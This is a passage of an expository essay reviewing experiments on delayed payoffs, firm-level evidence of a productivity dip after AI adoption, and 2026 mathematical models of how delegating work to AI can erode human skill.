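Rahmandad and Michael Shayne Gary put people in charge of a simulated service business and described the results in a 2018 conference summary, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*. Every simulated quarter, participants set the staff's pay and the complexity of their work. Profit had the two peaks described earlier for mass-market services. The researchers made the peak at high pay and complex tasks 50 per cent more profitable than the peak at low pay and simple tasks, but moving towards it cost money immediately and raised profit only later.

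Participants practised for four rounds of 24 quarters each, then chose a final strategy. They had a financial incentive to find the strategy with the best long-term results. The researchers randomly assigned each person to short or long delays, and to profits with or without random noise. They recruited 859 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively.

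Longer delays moved people towards low pay and simple work:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of longer delays | Standard error | Variation explained by the whole regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of work | −0.185 | 0.077 | 4.1% |
| Pay | −514 | 242 | 2.6% |
| Distance from the high-pay peak | +0.191 | 0.077 | 3.9% |
| Performance of the chosen strategy | −3,448 | 1,007 | 7.0% |

The direction of delay's effects is clearer than their size, because the summary gives no units and each figure is the effect of delay when the noise variable equals zero. The pattern of standard errors suggests that zero did not represent the condition without noise. If so, delay reduced performance by less than 3,448 in the conditions people actually played.

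The regressions also include noise and participants' age, gender, education, income, employment and service experience. Together with delay, these explain no more than 7 per cent of the variation in any outcome. Delay shifted the average choice, but its length barely helps predict what a particular person chose. The simulated firms did become more alike, and according to the abstract of *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, most participants converged on the less profitable strategy.

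*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports experiments with both experienced managers and general participants. Longer delays led both groups to favour quick returns. Noise reduced performance only when delays were short.

### The Harvard game

In a simpler task called the Harvard game, a player repeatedly presses one of two buttons. The quick button always pays more on the current press, but using it lowers what both buttons pay on later presses. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, used prizes of 2 cents. If n of the player's last ten presses were on the slow button, the chances of a prize were

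slow button: (2/3) × (n/10)

quick button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10)

Pressing the quick button gains the player a third of a prize on average, but it also leaves one fewer slow press in the player's record for the next ten turns. This lowers the chance of a prize by a fifteenth on each of those turns, for a total loss of two thirds of a prize, twice the gain. Over 800 presses, a player who used only the slow button would earn $10.67 on average, compared with $5.33 for one who used only the quick button.

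Sims and colleagues told 12 students that they could win between about $5 and $11, but not how the buttons worked. The students pressed the slow button 46 per cent of the time and earned $7.72 on average. Seven clearly favoured the quick button and three the slow one. As a group they did not improve significantly over the 800 presses.

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein called the habit of choosing whatever currently pays more "melioration". In *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993), Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues tested what strengthens it. They scored players on a scale where 1 is the best policy and 0 is pure melioration. In a game with 64 players, the average was 0.81 when payoffs depended on the last six choices and 0.67 when they depended on the last 20.

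The way the payoff appeared also mattered. Players chose the quick option almost 80 per cent of the time when its advantage was a shorter wait for each coin, but only about 30 per cent of the time when its advantage was a more valuable coin, with the value shown on the screen. Players could notice a displayed number falling, but they had to estimate the length of a wait.

Telling people what to do has helped less than one might expect. *Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) describes one fairly explicit hint that improved choices only briefly and a similar one that had no effect. Tunney and Shanks did get people to choose well by regularly showing them how their results compared with the best possible result and giving them about 1,000 presses to learn. However, *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006) used a variant of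 that task and found that poor choices persisted despite such feedback.

Showing the two consequences separately may be a more reliable remedy. In Stillwell and Tunney's version, the quick button always paid 10 points and the other always paid 5, but repeated use of the quick button made the game end sooner. Players could watch their points and remaining time on separate displays, and they learned to choose well much earlier than in the usual game. Those who chose well knew each button's effect on how fast time ran out, but had not worked out the full rule.

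### Investing in skill

The closest laboratory parallel to building capability is an experiment by Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalaycı (2025), in *No Pain, No Gain*. In each of ten periods, 201 online participants could invest up to 100 pence in a stock of skill. With e for the amount invested and S for the stock, which started at 100, the rules were

return this period = 5e − 8e² / (1 + S)

stock next period = e + S/2

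Half of a person's skill fades each period, but the more skill they have, the less it costs to invest. Investing 32p in the first period earns about 79p, the most possible in that period. The best opening investment for total earnings is about 64p, which loses about 4p but leaves a stock of skill of 114 instead of 82. A person who follows the best path earns less than the short-sighted investor in each of the first three periods, overtakes them in total earnings in the seventh, and finishes with 614p against 386p.

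Participants knew the rules in advance, had the equations and diagrams, and had to pass a test of understanding. They faced no risk, but nobody told them the best path or the most they could earn. They played all ten periods five times. In the control group, average earnings rose from 311p in the first round to 396p in the fifth, mostly during the first three rounds, and nobody reached 614p.

On the best path, investment rises throughout the first four periods. By the later rounds, about 60 per cent of participants were instead cutting investment throughout those periods, and no more than 5 per cent were steadily raising it. People who followed the falling pattern in one round had an 85 per cent chance of following it in the next, and less than a 1 per cent chance of switching to the rising one. In 55 per cent of rounds, people in the control group overestimated how close they had come to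 the maximum by more than ten percentage points.

The screen may have made the mistake more likely. When participants moved a slider, they immediately saw the current period's return change, but not the effect on later periods. Gunawardena and colleagues designed the screen this way to imitate real life, where a person feels the effort of practice today and can't see next year's skill. Participants would probably have chosen better if the screen had also shown total earnings over all ten periods.

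*Dynamic Investment and Coordination in Teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2026) studied skill that two people build together. More than 600 participants played in pairs. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay a cost, c, to raise the team's skill by b for the rest of the game. They then chose between a team task and a safe individual task. The team task paid each player the current level of team skill, but only if both chose it.

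Participants invested less than was best for the pair, but considerably more when each investment added more skill. At baseline, 43 per cent of teams reached full efficiency. Teams whose members were better at reading other people's mental states did somewhat better.

Players could underinvest in this way even if they judged the delay correctly. If both players choose the team task in all r remaining rounds, including the current one, an investment earns the investor b × r and the pair twice that. Suppose an investment costs 9 and adds 2 a round to each player's earnings. A player who cares only about his or her own earnings will stop investing when fewer than five rounds remain, although the pair would still gain with three or four left. A player may also hold back for fear that the partner will choose the individual task. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that incentives affect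 investment in skill, but weak evidence that people misunderstand late benefits.

### Impatience, poor learning or too little exploration

People might choose badly in these games because they are impatient and prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. They might also fail to learn the delay and so never connect a payoff with the choice that caused it. Or they might explore sensibly but give up the better option too soon, because its early results are poor and they have seen no reason to continue.

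Impatience for money is an unlikely cause in most of these games, because a session lasts about an hour and people usually collect their winnings at the end. Herrnstein and colleagues tested for a more immediate kind of impatience, eagerness to see the next coin land. In their game, choosing the coin that fell faster made later coins fall more slowly. When players kept the coins, this eagerness would lead them to the wrong choice. In another version, players lost a cent for every coin that fell, so they did best by making coins fall slowly overall, and the same eagerness would lead them to the right choice. But when their last ten choices counted, they still averaged only about 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 when they were earning coins. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that impatience played at most a small part.

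People can also handle a delay well when they can see it. *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments* describes a task with a fixed time limit, by Schweighofer and colleagues, in which people chose between a small, quick reward and a larger, slower one. Their choices were nearly optimal.

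## Firm statistics on the productivity dip after adopting new technology

Researchers designed most of the laboratory games so that the option with the early loss was the better one. If productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology, its managers have no such assurance and must decide whether they are in a worse-before-better dip or have made a bad purchase. Economists have looked for evidence in national accounts and in census records of thousands of firms.

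In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) gave this name to a fall and later rise in measured productivity after firms adopt a new general purpose technology, such as electricity or computers. These technologies spread through the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions, but they often seem to do little for productivity at first. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics.

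### Two reasons why productivity falls

The first reason is that statisticians don't count some of what firms produce. A firm that installs new software also has to train people and redesign its procedures. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but they don't count the training and new procedures as an output, so productivity seems to fall. Later these uncounted assets help the firm produce more, and productivity seems to rise more than it really does.

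The hypothetical worker who doubled the time spent on improvement shows the same effect. A statistician would record the initial drop in output as an 11 per cent fall in productivity, although each hour of production yielded as much as before and the added improvement time went into building capability.

The second reason is disruption. People make mistakes with an unfamiliar system and parts arrive at the wrong time, so an hour of production yields less. This drop in capability is more dangerous, because a firm close to its tipping point may never recover.

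Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of the accounting error with a formula that adds up the following term for each kind of capital:

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (q − 1) × s × (i − k)

Here s is investment as a share of output, i is the growth rate of investment, k is the growth rate of installed capital, and q is the stock-market value per dollar of measured investment. If a dollar of software adds $10 to a firm's value, the formula treats the other $9 as training, procedures and similar assets. Suppose software investment is 2 per cent of output and grows five percentage points faster than the stock of software. Measured productivity growth is then too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, measured productivity growth is too high.

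By this method, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure because of assets that accompanied computer hardware and software. In their 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no J-curve for research and development, because firms had raised that spending at a steady rate for decades. The correction also did not explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, because it raised growth before 2004 by more than it raised growth afterwards. They judged the effects of AI to be "small but growing".

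The formula can't separate the two reasons, because q covers both the uncounted assets and the cost of disruption. It also can't show that a particular dip will end. The model assumes that investors price firms correctly and that investments earn back their cost on average, so the later gain is one of its assumptions.

### Industrial AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study AI in factories for *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Brynjolfsson is a co-author, so this is not an independent test of his idea. One data set is a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants for 2021, which asked about AI in tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI. The other data set follows about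 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012, when the researchers assume almost none used AI, to 2017 and 2021.

Each of the three comparisons gives the change in productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use. The standard deviation measures how widely AI use varies.

| Comparison | Change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 that were alike in size, equipment, management and other respects | −1.33% |
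| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on having the expertise | −44% |

The first comparison may mislead because plants that use AI could have been different beforehand. McElheran and colleagues found no sign that well-run plants adopted AI first, which is economists' usual worry because it would make the technology look better than it is. If anything, plants with low productivity in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021. The researchers find this reassuring, but it could mean that part of the 1.33 per cent difference existed before the AI. The second comparison removes any lasting difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself.

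The third comparison is an attempt to isolate the effect of AI. The survey asked managers what had kept them from using AI, and about 12 per cent named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6 per cent less per worker. If AI is the only reason for the lower output, the effect of a full standard deviation is

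−0.064 ÷ 0.083 ≈ −0.77

in natural logarithms, or a fall of 54 per cent in output per worker. When the researchers also allow for each plant's equipment, the result is −0.587, or a fall of 44 per cent. The standard error implies a range from about 13 to 65 per cent.

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by 12. If the plants that did not report a lack of expertise were 1 per cent less productive for a reason unrelated to AI use, this would appear as a loss of about 11 per cent. For example, a manager who has studied AI closely enough to know which skills are missing may run a better plant than one who never considered it. McElheran and colleagues checked workshops that make small custom batches and firms with a single plant, two groups in which expertise made no difference to AI use. Productivity in these groups did not clearly differ with expertise, which is some evidence against such a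 cause.

Even if the 44 per cent figure is right, it applies only to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. These plants were less digitized than most and probably had poorer data to train the AI on. One or two per cent is a better estimate of a typical adopter's loss.

### Signs of real disruption

McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses are not just an accounting error. In estimates based on the same question about expertise, AI use reduced profits and increased the stock of half-finished goods. The fall in profits alone doesn't establish disruption, since spending on training also lowers profits. The half-finished goods are better evidence because they suggest that work was flowing less smoothly, although a plant may also build up stocks deliberately while testing a new system.

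The strongest evidence comes from plants more than 25 years old, which accounted for most of the loss. When these plants used more AI, they gave up established management practices. Fewer front-line workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Workers who follow these figures can spot a fault and trace its cause, so the plants were losing part of their capability. The data don't show whether they later rebuilt it.

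The loss was smaller, and not clearly different from zero, in plants that ran continuously and rarely switched products. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also lost less. Plants without AI had about 40 per cent higher output per worker if other plants in the same firm used it, according to an estimate that relies on the same survey question. A firm might therefore gain overall from a system that hurts the plant where it is installed.

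### What changed between the drafts

McElheran and colleagues took their newest draft, dated December 2025, to a conference in July 2026. Its main results are the same as those of the April 2025 draft, but it correctly converts the −0.587 into a loss of 44 per cent. The April draft gave the loss as "over 60 percentage points", a figure that MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats.

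McElheran and colleagues had dropped the phrase "causal evidence" from their abstract by July 2025. In the newer text, they write that they do not aim to produce definitive causal estimates, though they still write in the conclusion that AI adoption "robustly causes" short-run losses.

McElheran and colleagues now attribute about half of the loss at old plants to abandoned management practices, up from about a third in their April draft. The underlying estimates are the same, but in April they divided logarithms (0.39 by 1.133), and now they divide percentages (32 by 68). The earlier figure is sounder because successive percentage losses multiply rather than add.

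### Who recovered

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than other firms over those four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with additional growth of 0.8 percentage points in employment, 0.5 in sales and 0.3 in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, the same amount of AI use had been associated with a 2.6 per cent fall in sales. The two estimates adjust for different things, but a rough comparison suggests that the average surviving adopter had regained less than a fifth of its lost sales by 2021. The study therefore shows that adopters had begun to recover, but not that they ended up ahead.

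It is also unclear whether the firms that lost productivity were the ones that recovered. The estimates imply these changes for firms of different ages, again for one standard deviation more AI use:

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 40 years | −3.4% | +0.1% |

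Young firms gained from the start and kept gaining, while old firms lost and barely recovered. The average across both groups dips and then grows, even if few individual firms followed that path. Old firms may need more time to recover, but the data end too soon to show whether they do. The data also don't record the year each firm adopted AI, so they can't be used to measure how long a dip lasts.

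The later figures leave out firms that closed. If AI adoption pushed some weak firms out of business, the survivors' growth overstates what a new adopter can expect, as it does in the simulations by Rahmandad and colleagues. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their long-run estimates are probably too favourable.

### Generative AI

The AI in these data was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar systems built into production, and all of it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An office worker can start using a language model in an afternoon without anyone rebuilding a production line, so the early disruption from language models could be much smaller.

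Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for a change after that date. They used a language model to search the transcripts of 13,331 listed companies' calls with investors for statements that the company was using AI. A company counted as an adopter once it had made such statements in two quarters running. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted AI and compared their yearly growth:

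| Difference in yearly growth | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (borderline) |
| Employment | −0.3 points (not clearly different from zero) | −0.7 points |

Only the earlier period shows a dip. Nearly half of the later gain in revenue per employee reflects slower hiring, not higher sales. The later period also mixes earlier and newer adopters. For example, it includes the third year of use at a company that adopted AI in early 2020 and the first year at a company that adopted in 2023. A recovery among the earlier adopters could hide a dip among the newer ones. Rice and Guerrini suggest that the J-curve's upswing may be starting.

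Surveys of executives don't show a dip either. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives and found modest gains. The executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected 3 per cent in 2026 (*AI Survey Appendix*). These are managers' own estimates, and someone who approved the spending may be inclined to see a benefit. A question about a whole year or three years would also miss a dip of a few months.

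### An argument open to both sides

People who defend spending on AI often point to the J-curve when the results are disappointing. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas compares the lack of a clear effect in national statistics with the early years of computers and thinks the same process is probably at work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less sure. He wrote that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added "Maybe not" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

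A firm that limits its use of AI to keep people skilled can make the same argument. Suppose two accounting firms each see output fall by 3 per cent in a year. One has just brought in an AI system and is reorganizing around it. The other has used such a system for years and now has junior staff prepare every fifth tax return by hand. Both say the loss is temporary and that they are building something valuable. The fall in output is not evidence for either claim. The first firm would have to show that its new procedures are improving, and the second that its junior staff are learning to prepare a return without help.

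The absence of a dip doesn't show that adoption is going well either. If people lose skill through lack of practice, delegating work to AI could produce an early gain and a later loss, as cutting improvement time did for the hypothetical worker. Higher revenue per employee and slower hiring since late 2022 could reflect either an immediate benefit from AI or the early stage of a better-before-worse pattern. Company accounts can't show which is happening, as *The Capability Transfer* argues about the wage bill.

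## Models of skill loss when work is delegated to AI

Office workers keep their skills mostly by doing the work itself, so they can lose skill without anyone deciding to cut training, whereas a supervisor has to decide to skip maintenance. When an analyst delegates a report to an AI system, she gets the report sooner but loses an hour of practice. Delegation can therefore produce the better-before-worse pattern even in a firm with plenty of time.

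Several groups modeled this idea mathematically in 2026. Their models all treat skill as a stock that practice increases and delegation reduces. The models differ in who decides how much to delegate, how far ahead that person looks, and how lost skill comes back. These choices explain most of the differences in their results.

### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a decision-maker who sets the share of the work to delegate. With S for skill and u for the share delegated, from 0 to 1,

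output = (1 − u)·S + (α + β·S − γ·u)·u

dS/dt = κ·[M·(1 − u) − S]

The term (1 − u)·S is what the worker produces unaided, and the rest is what the AI contributes. α is the part of the AI's benefit that is the same for every user, and β·S is the part that depends on the worker's skill. A chatbot used to draft standard reports has a high α and a low β, because a first-year associate gets almost as much from it as a senior partner. The same chatbot has a low α and a high β when used for strategy advice, because it offers little until an experienced consultant asks it the right questions. The γ term makes each further step of delegation less useful, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

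In the skill equation, M is the highest skill the worker could reach and κ is the speed at which skill adjusts. If the share of work delegated, u, stays constant, skill settles at M·(1 − u), so an analyst who delegates half her work ends up with half the skill she could reach.

The decision-maker knows all this and maximizes the present value of output. The arithmetic is simplest when β = 1, where the AI adds the same amount whatever the worker's skill. The best share to delegate is then

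u = [α − κM/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

where δ is the yearly rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. Caosun and Aral use 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years. With M = 1, γ = 1 and κ = 0.3, as in one of their figures, and α = 1, their equations give these results for a worker who starts at full skill:

| | The worker decides | The manager decides |
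|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output at first, compared with no AI | +10.9% | +19.3% |
| Time until output falls below its old level | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Long-run skill, compared with no AI | −12.5% | −26.2% |
| Long-run output, compared with no AI | −1.6% | −6.9% |
| Present value to the worker, in years of unaided output | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Even the patient, fully informed worker accepts a permanent loss of output. Delegating raises output for the first seven years and lowers it slightly after that, so its net present value is positive, at about two months' output. At this discount rate, the worker accepts this trade-off whenever α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range nobody would delegate, and above it delegating raises output permanently. The range disappears as δ approaches zero, so when β = 1 the long-run loss comes entirely from valuing early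 output more than late output. Warning the decision-maker about skill loss would not change the decision, because the model assumes the decision-maker already knows about it.

Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only when the worker's lifetime gain is lower than it would have been without AI. Workers who decide for themselves how much to delegate never fall into the trap, because they could choose not to delegate at all. When β = 1, a manager puts the worker in the trap by delegating more than twice the share the worker would have chosen. The manager in the table delegates slightly more than that, and the worker loses about 11 days' output.

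Workers may also value skill for reasons their employer ignores, such as being able to find another job. In this example, if these reasons add more than a sixth to the value of each unit of skill, the worker ends up worse off even under a manager who is as patient as the worker. The model also counts all output as the worker's gain. Someone on a fixed salary may get none of the early surplus but will still have less skill in the next job.

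The augmentation trap is not always a capability trap. When β is 1 or more, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts, and the harm comes from a conflict between two people's time horizons. A reinforcing loop appears only when β is below 1. Less skilled workers then gain more from AI, so they delegate more, practise less and lose more skill.

Caosun and Aral illustrate this loop with an example in which workers who start below a third of their potential lose all their skill, while the others reach their full potential. The example is doubtful, at least in the paper's April 2026 version, which they have since revised. With the example's values (α = 2.5, β = 0.3, γ = 1, M = 5, κ = δ = 0.1), a complete beginner who never delegated would produce output with a present value of 25, against 15 for one who delegated everything. A decision-maker with the example's discount rate would therefore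 choose practice over full delegation, but a manager with a three-year horizon would prefer full delegation to none.

### When people delegate whatever AI does better

Nobody plans ahead in the model of Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. People delegate more when the AI does better work than they do and less when they do better themselves. With A for the AI's skill, and all quantities between 0 and 1 except the two constants D and v,

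dS/dt = S(1 − S)·[(1 − u)(1 − S) − D·u·S]

du/dt = v·u(1 − u)·[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − u)(1 − S) represents learning from tasks people do unaided, which is greater the further they are from perfect. The term D·u·S is the skill lost by delegating, which is larger when people have more skill. The factor S(1 − S) keeps skill within its limits. In the delegation equation, (1 − S)² measures how far the person's work falls short of perfect and (1 − A)² does the same for the AI. The constant v sets how quickly people change their habits.

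If a rule fixed the share delegated, u, skill would settle at a single level, (1 − u)/(1 − u + D·u). With D = 2, a person who always delegated 30 per cent would end up with a skill of 0.54. When people instead adjust the share to performance, they create a reinforcing loop that settles at either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation.

An unstable balance point lies between these outcomes, where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates a share (1 − A)/(1 − A + D·A) of the work. A boundary curve through this point works like a tipping point, but it depends on both skill and the share delegated. The more skilled people are, the more they can delegate without crossing it.

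Better AI lowers the boundary, which is the delegated share above which a person eventually loses all skill. With D = 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the balance point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 33 per cent. With an AI skill of 0.8, it is at a skill of 0.8 and a share of 11 per cent. A person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20 per cent of the work is below the boundary with the weaker AI and eventually reaches full skill. With the better AI, the boundary at a skill of 0.5 is at most 11 per cent, so the same person eventually loses all skill.

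The better AI delays the moment when people start to rely on themselves, because their skill must now reach 0.8 instead of 0.5 before their own work is the better choice. It does not drain skill any faster. In both cases the person's skill at first grows at the same rate, so an early test of unaided performance wouldn't tell the two cases apart. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for every starting point there is a level of AI skill above which the person ends up delegating everything.

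They also prove that people who start out worse than the AI eventually do worse than if they had never used it. The lasting loss begins no later than the point when they would have matched the AI by practicing without it. For someone who starts with a skill of 0.4, that point comes about 15 times later if the AI's skill is 0.9 than if it is 0.5. Delegation therefore looks successful for longer when the AI is better.

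This result depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so outperforms any imperfect AI. The assumption becomes less believable as AI improves. If AI is better than people can ever become, delegating everything gives permanently better results, but people lose the ability to check the AI or manage without it. Caosun and Aral's equations allow for this case when α − γ is greater than M.

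A third model, in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), assumes that people put in only as much effort as a task is worth to them, and that effort builds skill. Suppose a task is worth ten units of input and a worker's skill supplies four. She adds six units of effort without AI, but only three with an AI that supplies the other three. Her output is the same but she learns less, and this doesn't require an impatient manager or a change in habits.

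Better AI can then lower average output in the long run, but only if skill fades quickly and the lost learning outweighs the AI's direct help. Aouad and colleagues expect this for newly learned, advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, but not for basic ones. They assume that people ignore how using AI affects their future skill, but find that output can also fall when people take it into account. They add that output can fall without any loss of skill, when people make less effort because they expect the AI to help and it then fails. A fall in output after a firm adopts AI therefore doesn't show that its people have become less able.

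According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), reliable AI creates a different problem. When the AI fails less often, a firm needs human skills less often, and people use those skills less. In the paper's model, workers less capable than the AI can keep learning by staying involved in the task, but this slows the work at first, which is the worse-before-better pattern.

### Whether lost skill comes back

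In Caosun and Aral's model, workers who stop delegating regain half of their lost skill in 2.3 years, however low it has fallen. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that people need some skill in order to learn more:

learning = r·(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − u)

The constant r sets the speed of learning. The constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little, though about 25 times more slowly than people with half of full skill. They conclude that near-total dependence is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

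Their equation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A person with no skill who stopped using AI would take about 4.3 times as long to reach half of full skill as a person who started at a quarter. If recovery from zero took 200 years, recovery from a quarter would take more than 45, which is hard to believe of any ordinary skill. When Park and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, the recovery time fell from 78 time units to 28, so even a 25-fold change in this assumption made less than a threefold difference. A stronger obstacle to recovery is that the AI is still available, and people who have lost their skill have no immediate reason to stop using it.

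Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and an AI with a given fraction of expert human ability, and found that better AI can make a population suddenly less capable. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI had less than 0.80 of expert ability, but was 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. With the AI at 0.90, requiring people to work without it one day in five raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raised it to 0.53.

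Chance events in the simulation cause the sudden drop near 0.85 by pushing people across the boundary. Without them, people who start with full skill and little delegation keep their skill until the AI fully matches the experts. Park and colleagues estimate from benchmark scores that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, but they describe the threshold as a hypothesis from the model, not an observed fact. A ratio of test scores is also a poor guide to how much of their work people will delegate.

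### Savings that do not reveal the loss

Ina Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors do the tasks that need only written knowledge, which make up half the work in 2022. Seniors do the tasks that need judgement. AI helps most with the juniors' half, and AI companies gradually learn to cover more of the rest. Juniors become seniors only by practising unaided on tasks that AI doesn't cover, so the firm trains fewer seniors when juniors delegate more or when AI covers more tasks.

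| Scenario | Change in wage bill by 2035 | Training of new seniors in 2035 (2022 = 1) | Work lost for lack of seniors, 2035 | Work lost for lack of seniors, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −21% | 0.36 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work unaided | −23% | 0.59 | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Everyone must delegate at least 90% | −18% | 0.10 | 8.4% | 23.0% |
| AI agents make it easier to delegate more | −40% | 0.00 | 6.5% | 26.4% |

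The wage bill falls in all 17 scenarios that Catrinescu simulated, whether or not the firm still trains successors. The firm that forces everyone to delegate saves almost as much as the baseline firm while training less than a third as many seniors. These savings follow partly from the model's assumptions, because the firm has a fixed amount of work and pays fixed wages, so it needs fewer people whenever AI makes them more productive.

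Giving juniors unaided work makes a firm's performance worse before it gets better. In 2035 the firm loses more work than the baseline firm because juniors do hard tasks less well, but by 2050 it loses about half as much. In 2035 it also pays about 4 per cent more in wages than the baseline firm. Its percentage saving looks larger only because it started with a larger staff.

The dates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast AI companies learn to do tasks that need judgement, or how much of a firm's work is too specific to that firm for them to learn. The decline in training depends much less on these unknowns than on delegation. If juniors delegated nothing, training in 2035 would be at 98% of its old level instead of 36%.

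Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also hide a loss. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, although everyone is doing worse.

### The case that delegation builds other skills

Heydari also makes the main argument against treating delegation as a simple loss of skill. Doing a task, checking someone else's work and deciding which problem to solve are different abilities, and delegation can weaken one while strengthening another. It can also give people time to learn something more valuable. Caosun and Aral concede that a programmer who delegates routine code may lose fluency in a language but become better at designing systems or judging the AI's output. Their model omits these gains,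 and they accept that including them could turn some of its losses into benefits.

Research on earlier tools offers some support for this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills, but it treats the effect of generative AI as an open question. Students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision for them as well as do the arithmetic.

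Heydari simulated an organization in which three specialists, each paired with an AI, must all get their part right for a case to succeed. The organization had time for only one review per period. Each review gave the specialist a chance to improve, and each correction could improve the AI. Assigning reviews according to what people and AIs had learned so far produced 11 per cent more output, after costs, than assigning them at random. People and AIs both became more capable, but the specialists in the simulation could not forget anything. Once every AI had reached its highest level, the best policy was to stop reviewing, which did not reduce anyone's skill. If skill faded without practice, as in the other models, it would begin to decline at that point.

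Park and colleagues tested the argument about freed time by adding a second skill to their model. In the model, people who spent all the time they saved on one skill on the other saw their total skill rise slightly, but this gain disappeared once the AI could do both tasks well. That result follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't show that people would run out of other useful things to learn.

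Catrinescu objects that juniors have to find out when the AI was wrong in order to learn to supervise it. They can find out when a senior catches the mistake, when it causes trouble later, or when they do the task without AI and compare the results. If seniors are scarce and mistakes take a long time to cause trouble, juniors have to rely on doing the task themselves. Catrinescu leaves open whether they could learn enough by using AI and being held responsible for the results.

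People may also check AI less without losing any ability. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, each check is less likely to find one, so checking seems less worthwhile. Heydari points out that holding people responsible for errors may be enough to restore their effort, but people who have lost the skill need practice or retraining. A test of unaided performance can distinguish lost skill from reduced effort only if people have a reason to try.

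### What has been measured

Experiments have measured the early gain in output from AI, and some trials and clinical records show that people perform worse unaided after using it. These results are not enough for the equations, which also depend on how skill changes over years of partial delegation, how quickly people relearn and whether they delegate more as their skill falls.

Park and colleagues come closest to fitting a model to data. They estimated the rate of forgetting separately for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, each time choosing the value that matched one observed decline. As they acknowledge, a model with a free parameter can always match a single decline, so the match doesn't test the model.

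They also fitted their model to 102 average scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model explained 95 per cent of the variation in mathematics scores. However, they used the spread of the internet as their measure of delegation, and almost all the scores predate generative AI. Scores also fell for other reasons, including the pandemic. A separate straight line for each country fitted slightly better, but this required 30 parameters.

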